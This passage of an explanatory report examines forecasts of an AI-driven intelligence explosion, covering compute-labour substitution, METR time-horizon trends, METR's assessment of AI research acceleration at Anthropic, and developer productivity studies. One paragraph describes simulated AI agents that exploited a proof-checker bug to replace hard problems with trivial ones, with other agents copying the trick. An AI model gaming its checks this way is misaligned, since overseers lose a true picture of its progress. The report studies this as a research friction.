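| σ below 1 (labour needs computing) | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion.

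To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing.

But perhaps researchers learn much only from experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that a single experiment of that size became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

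So whether the same 27 observations support an explosion or exclude it depends on the assumption used. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

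A value of σ a little below 1 would still allow very fast progress. If labour and computing start with equal weight, unlimited labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 if σ is 0.5, 32 if σ is about 0.83, and 512 if σ is 0.9. At 32 times the present pace, progress that now takes a decade would take less than four months. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI who expect computing to stop a software-driven acceleration eventually if σ is below 1, but who know of no good estimate of how soon.

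History counts against very low values of σ, at least for computing as a whole. Since 2012, the computing available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and human research effort by only three or four, yet a shortage of people didn't stop progress. The argument is weaker if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because the number of those has grown much less. The elasticity might also change. Whitfill has suggested that if σ starts above 1 and later falls below it, progress could speed up for a while and then die down.

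A shortage of chips would therefore mostly lengthen the takeoff. Even with σ at zero, progress wouldn't stop, because companies keep buying chips. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### How strong the feedback is at present

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assesses the feedback without knowing σ by using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many AI benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If software efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, progress keeps accelerating on its own only when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

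The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If AI's effect on productivity was close to zero at the start of that period, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The true figure is likely to be lower, because people probably overestimate such gains and engineering is only part of research. A 15% gain per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

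That margin seems comfortable, but it depends on the assumption that software efficiency triples each year. The same paper lists another estimate of tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. The gain per point also appears to be rising, so a result for the past two years may not hold for the next two.

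Acceleration could also start and then stop. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the total cost can fall by at most half. AI may also speed up easily checked work, such as making code run faster, well before it helps with messier skills that the rest of the economy needs. A note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviews possible bottlenecks in data, computing and experiments. The evidence for each was less than overwhelming, and a long and rapid acceleration could not be ruled out.

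The current speed of progress isn't a reliable sign of self-amplification either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast without it.

### Data, money and slow experiments

Several of the frictions that Genewein and colleagues describe could delay human-level AI as well as lengthen the takeoff. Developers may run out of high-quality human-written text later this decade. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse, but a model can use extra computation to improve its answers and then learn from the best ones. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in much this way. Genewein and colleagues think that a shortage of data may slow progress without fundamentally blocking it.

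The effect of slower investment is easier to calculate. The estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute combines hardware that gets 1.5 times better per dollar, investment that grows 2.5-fold and algorithms that become three times as efficient. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes three years. If investment stopped growing but the other two trends continued, it would take about 4.6 years. Algorithms might then improve more slowly too, since some improvements help mainly at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that algorithmic progress in small-scale training is only about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithmic progress slowed to that rate, the thousandfold gain would take about 8.5 years, nearly three times as long, even without any technical barrier.

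Self-improvement also requires a way to tell whether a change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. A company that automated its research with a flawed test could see its scores rise rapidly while making little real progress. People would have to find the fault and build a better test, which takes time that models based on smooth feedback leave out.

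Another friction, the "abstraction barrier", is more speculative. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, which already contains the concepts people have developed, and they may struggle to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model that had read only pre-Newtonian science could arrive at general relativity. Yet AI has already found results that no person had, such as faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). A computer can check such results by itself, but a new theory in biology or materials science needs physical experiments, and faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions. If superhuman AI depends on new concepts that need such experiments, takeoff could slow to the pace of laboratory science.

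### Limits to growth

Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to take over each time. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, doubted that this succession could keep accelerating. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted curves to lists of major milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology. An S-curve could describe them as well as an exponential, and on the S-curve the rate of change was near its peak and would soon decline. Both fits depend on which events count as milestones, which is a subjective choice. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that such disputes are largely about how people interpret the history of technology, not about technical facts.

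Past growth is weak evidence of how near a ceiling is. On the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is only 0.1% slower than at the start, but at most ten doublings remain. At one doubling every 4.5 months, these would take less than four years if growth didn't slow. An observer could therefore see almost perfectly exponential growth until shortly before it flattened.

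People have also predicted limits on computing growth too early. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's work. Chip makers' plans in 2005 covered two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in the early 2020s as in 2005. Computing power and computing per dollar are different measures, but the industry clearly found improvements it had not planned at the time.

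Researchers have tried to estimate how far AI software is from its limits. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, put r at about 1.7 and the physical limits about ten orders of magnitude away. If r falls steadily to zero over that distance, it drops below 1 after about four orders of magnitude, so progress would accelerate until software was roughly ten thousand times as efficient and then slow down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the limits 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the point of full automation, which is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

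A ceiling in that range would not prevent the event Good described, but it could prevent the one Kurzweil described. If intelligence rose in proportion to efficiency, which nobody has shown, an efficiency improvement of six orders of magnitude would allow a millionfold gain in intelligence but not the billionfold gain Kurzweil has also predicted.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI would require a thorough understanding of human thought. They saw no reason to expect that understanding to grow exponentially just because computing power does. They wrote that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They didn't claim that a singularity was impossible,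 but they expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen supposed. He argued that the genome, which holds the instructions for building the brain, contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, so much of the brain has to consist of similar patterns repeated many times. But a short set of instructions can produce a system that is very hard to understand, and the genome doesn't include what a brain learns from experience.

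Since then, AI has advanced mainly because companies trained large networks on large amounts of data. They needed neither the theory of thought that Allen considered necessary nor the detailed copying of the brain that Kurzweil expected. The complexity brake is therefore a much weaker argument against the 2029 date for human-level AI. It is still an argument against the 2045 date, because people can't connect a brain to artificial neurons without understanding how the brain works.

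### Slower effects

Some sceptics expect AI to improve quickly but the world to change slowly. In his 2005 review, Quiggin complained that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. Yet anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. He thought people who work with computers mistake fast change in their own field for fast change everywhere.

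In 2026 he considered demand the most relevant part of the old review. By a standard economic principle, how much cheaper computing adds to growth depends on how much more of it people buy. Suppose computing makes up 5% of all spending and its price halves ten times, to about a thousandth of what it was. If people buy 41% more each time the price halves, they end up with 32 times as much computing but spend only 1/32 as much on it. Computing then makes up less than 0.2% of spending, and even very fast further progress adds little to economic growth. If people instead more than double their purchases with each halving, computing takes a growing share of spending and its progress matters more and more.

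AI may be closer to the second case than earlier computing was, because it can take over work for which companies now pay salaries. Even then, the tasks that still need people would slow the rest. So far the measured effect is small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

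Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the institutional side of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from adoption, which can go no faster than people and organisations change, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. A hospital or court can have a highly capable system and still need years to change its procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that benchmarks are a poor measure of usefulness at work. A model can pass a bar exam without being able to do most of what a lawyer does.

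How much slow adoption would delay the singularity depends on how the singularity is defined. Good's intelligence explosion could take place inside a few companies while most hospitals and courts carried on as before, so slow adoption would hardly delay it. But if the singularity means that life changes faster than people can follow, slow adoption delays it directly. Kurzweil's merger is even more vulnerable to delay, because regulators would have to approve brain devices and millions of people would then have to accept them.

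Slow adoption of AI can also slow improvements in its capability. AI companies pay for chips largely with investors' money, and investors expect revenue later. If customers adopt AI too slowly, funding could level off, causing the delays calculated above. Fast adoption would speed up progress, since companies could use the extra revenue to buy more chips and build better AI.

### Deliberate slowing

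Companies or governments could also decide to slow AI down, a possibility that many conditional forecasts leave out by assumption.

Genewein and colleagues think that accidents, military or political misuse, or a public backlash could lead to limits on further development. Governments could require licences for training runs above a certain size, or safety tests before release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

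Competition works against a deliberate slowdown, as Vinge argued in 1993. A country that slows down alone may lose economic and military power to one that doesn't, and companies may move to places with weaker rules. Genewein and colleagues call coordinated global governance an elusive and perhaps unrealistic goal. A ban would have to be worldwide and last indefinitely to rule out a singularity. A temporary or national slowdown would only delay the date, perhaps by less than the length of the slowdown if research continued elsewhere.

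The effect of a slowdown depends on when it starts. A one-year worldwide pause before AI research is automated delays every later date by about a year. If r exceeds 1, the blow-up in Li and colleagues' model probably comes within two years of full automation, so a government that started then and needed two years to pass and enforce a law would probably be too late.

The dispute over σ also affects which restrictions would work. If AI researchers need more chips to make progress, limits on chips would effectively slow an intelligence explosion. But if they can replace experiments with better thinking, software could keep improving on the chips that companies already own.

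Governments are more likely to intervene if AI improves quickly and causes visible harm, so a slowdown is most likely in the scenarios that would otherwise bring the earliest dates. A forecaster therefore can't account for it by adding the same delay to every scenario. Allowing for a slowdown moves probability from the next few years to later ones, but it may hardly change the dates of someone who already expected slow progress.

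## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

Researchers measure the pace of AI by comparing the test scores of successive systems and by studying how much AI speeds up the people who build it. Test scores have risen faster since about 2024, despite the obstacles described above. It is harder to tell how much of that acceleration comes from AI helping to develop AI. Singularity dates depend heavily on the answer, because acceleration from this source can be self-reinforcing, unlike acceleration from a bigger budget or a one-off technical advance.

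### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where "length" means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation arrives at this figure. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

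p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one-half. If k is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project might have needed much less time.

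### From seven months to about four

In March 2025, METR found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends on both the version and the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
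|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The version 1.1 figure for the whole period uses the original estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not test again. Growth was faster in the later years with either set of tasks. But the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a month, to 4.3 months. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the line between them steeper. Ten doublings would take 3.6 years at 4.3 months each, or 2.4 years at 89 days each.

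Human completion times are another source of error, because METR treats them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redid the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date of any given horizon by about five months at 4.3 months per doubling. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

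Some doublings of the time horizon may also require more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in those years. The easy stretch can't explain the later rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

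### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. Version 1.1 of its test suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the length of the rest. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the result was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or nearly 16 months of progress at the recent pace. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

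METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its new test includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

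A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so a model's horizon would have to double 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. That would take about 20 months if each doubling took 3.6 months, and more than three years at the old pace of seven months. Even then, a model would complete only half of year-long tasks, and those tasks would have clear instructions and checkable answers.

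The update also includes work that calls for judgment, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can most easily train models by trial and error where a computer can check each answer, so skills such as choosing a research direction may improve more slowly. If full automation of AI research requires those skills, extrapolating the time horizon gives a date that is too early.

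Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by models' ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of the same models. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 4.3 months, the horizon in real work would be about 22 months behind the implied one. Naam finds that the gap has been growing, which would make the delay longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because he converted ECI scores into time horizons at lengths where METR had few tasks, but even an error of several doublings would leave a considerable gap.

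### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the shape of the trend

The ECI is less dependent on any one set of tasks, because the research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes it, can add new benchmarks as models master the old ones. Its method resembles the scoring of standardised exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability. A model of ability θ (theta) answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

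1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Fitting all the results together puts every model on one scale, even if no two took exactly the same tests. For reference, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval of about 151.5 to 158.4.

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. To identify the kind of acceleration, it compared eight possible trends on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. Among these trends, a straight line meant steady progress, a broken line meant a switch from one steady rate to another, and a hyperbola meant growth with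 a blow-up date. For the time horizon, Epoch AI used the logarithm, so a straight line meant steady doubling. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then repeated this with progressively more data.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies have trained less heavily for that setting. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

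A pair of straight lines suggests that the pace of progress changed once, around 2024, and was steady before and after. But several curves that keep accelerating predicted the data nearly as well, and six months is too short to tell them apart. For example, the index might rise by a constant 15 points a year, or it might start at that rate and the rate might grow by a third every year. After six months, the two paths would differ by only about 0.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score. Yet a gain of 60 points would take four years at the constant rate and about two years and eight months at the growing rate.

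### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Companies have newer models than the public does, and records of how they build them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of such records so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

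METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, a period when progress was already fast by the standards of 2023. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Taking the unpublished evidence into account as well, METR thinks the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3.

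Suppose a milestone is 30 index points away. At the old rate of 15 points a year, reaching it would take two years. The wait would be 1.8 years at 1.1 times the old rate, 1.4 years at 1.4 times, just over one year at 1.9 times, and 0.7 years at 2.9 times. The same data are therefore consistent with waits that differ by more than a year, even if the milestone is known and the rate stays constant from now on.

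Nobody knows how many points away a singularity is, or whether the index could register one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so 30 points correspond to a roughly hundredfold gain in efficiency, but we can't tell from this whether a model 30 points better could run a research laboratory. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI has units of equal size. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it can't show how much better. Whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the unit. If a time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight, its growth accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings.

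### A jump or a faster pace

Much of the dispute about METR's estimate concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a large model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic placed it about 5.8 points above the trend line for its earlier models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. A one-time jump of that size would bring all later milestones forward by about five months. If the rate of improvement has doubled instead, the remaining wait for any later milestone is half as long.

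There are good reasons to suspect a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computing power than the trend for Anthropic's models would imply, in which case the pace could later fall back. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released afterwards, scored close to the old trend line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that one could argue from public models alone for a jump followed by the old rate of progress. But he says the argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

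In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. At that slope, gaining the 30 points in the example would take about 1.2 years. So a forecaster who accepts the jump should still expect faster progress than before, though not as fast as METR's central estimate suggests.

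### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

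Outsiders can't check these judgments. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which depended on the missing material, but it says much of that material had several plausible interpretations. The published AECI data show that Anthropic's scores are rising faster but not why, so readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

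Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up 1.97-fold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,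 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Trials of AI coding tools

A controlled trial can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes in a company. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

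That result describes the tools of early 2025, and METR has since tried to replace it. In August 2025 it began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

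METR considers both figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back certain tasks because METR might have made them do them without AI. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, and ten others that take 2 hours either way. AI cuts her total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%, but if she leaves the first task out of the trial, METR measures no saving. As AI improves, more tasks become like the first one, so the trial can fail to measure the improvement it was meant to detect. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once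 and had trouble saying how long each task took.

METR therefore believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say how much more. Even a flawless trial of this kind wouldn't be enough to estimate singularity dates, because it would measure only how much faster programmers finish their tasks. An AI company's progress also depends on choosing good experiments and having the chips to run them.

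### What workers report

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid this kind of selection. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. METR asked them separately about speed and value, because AI also changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if she wouldn't have spent a week on it, she hasn't gained a week's worth of useful work.

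The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents put this gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The direction of the trend is easier to believe than its size, since people in the 2025 trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and they may not have been typical.

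Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the estimate means that AI tools help Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour without them, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely. An engineer who finishes her programming four times as fast could honestly report a fourfold gain even if her overall productivity had risen much less.

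### What eight times more code implies

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to take part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor to the company's software added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

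Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the figure still implies that Anthropic's researchers achieve more than twice as much as before, though others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, eight times as much code then makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as productive.

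The natural objection is that code may be a poor substitute for the rest of research. Kwa repeats the calculation for different values of the elasticity of substitution σ, which here describes how easily coding can replace other research work:

| σ | Gain in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
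| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The final column hardly changes because the eightfold figure already reflects how researchers divide their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time away from coding as it gets faster. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, and the time they save helps their other work a lot. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller gain in coding speed would produce the eightfold increase.

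The result is much more sensitive to how much time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose one-half because most people he asked found it reasonable. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives a gain of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. When he assumes that AI helps less with important code than with unimportant code, the gain falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI as without it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long, near the middle of that range, the company's true output has grown only 4.4-fold, and the gain in research is between 1.84 and 2.08.

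Researchers may also write code of little value, or program more because AI has made it more fun, whereas the calculation assumes that they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring the gain below two, and settles on about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by measuring how its researchers spend their time and how much of the new code is useful.

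A 2.83-fold gain for researchers still wouldn't double the pace of AI, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55. On that estimate, a 2.83-fold gain speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling its speed requires a gain of about 3.5-fold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's finding that the pace of AI progress has doubled, and estimates how much researchers' effective labour must have increased. AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If software alone accounts for the doubling, it must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so effective labour must have increased by the square of that speedup,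 or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

Cotra's and Kwa's figures refer to different times, since his data end in June 2026 and METR's in October, but most of the gap probably comes from their assumptions. If labour counts for two-thirds of research effort instead of half, the initial requirement falls from a 4–9-fold gain to a 2.8–5.2-fold gain. If labour counts for only one-third, as Ho and Whitfill assumed in their calculation for OpenAI, the requirement rises to 8–27-fold. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with any of the surveys, so a forecaster who gives labour that little weight has reason to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

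## Laboratory and design evidence on nanotechnology

Researchers can plot imperfect measurements of AI against time, but nobody has a similar plot for the nanotechnology Kurzweil assumes in his 2045 date. The evidence consists of design calculations from the 1980s and 1990s, a dispute about whether the designs could work, and a few experiments. The most relevant experiments date from the past year.

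### Two kinds of nanotechnology

The United States government defines nanotechnology mainly by scale, as work on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. Under the government's definition, nanotechnology is already a large industry that includes modern computer chips and the fatty particles, around 100 nanometres wide, that carry the RNA in some Covid vaccines. *A Carbon Layer Just 0.8 Nanometers Thick Could Help Chips Keep Shrinking* (Jain, 2026) describes insulating carbon films that keep their electrical properties even when only a few atoms thick.

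Those films are amorphous, meaning their atoms have no regular order. The manufacturer controls the film's thickness but not the position of individual atoms. Singularity forecasts that involve nanotechnology assume a much greater capability, called molecular nanotechnology, molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. Kurzweil's forecast also assumes robots that work inside a living brain. The New Atlantis (2004) observed that politicians in Washington believed they were funding molecular manufacturing, while much of the industry had more modest aims, such as stain-free trousers. This confusion matters for singularity dates because a company can make thinner films every year without improving at placing single atoms.

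### Drexler's proposal

The idea of atomically precise manufacturing comes largely from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In 1981 he pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order set by genetic instructions. Drexler proposed that engineers could learn to design new proteins, use them as parts for simple machines, and use those machines to build better ones from tougher materials. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he called the eventual result an "assembler".

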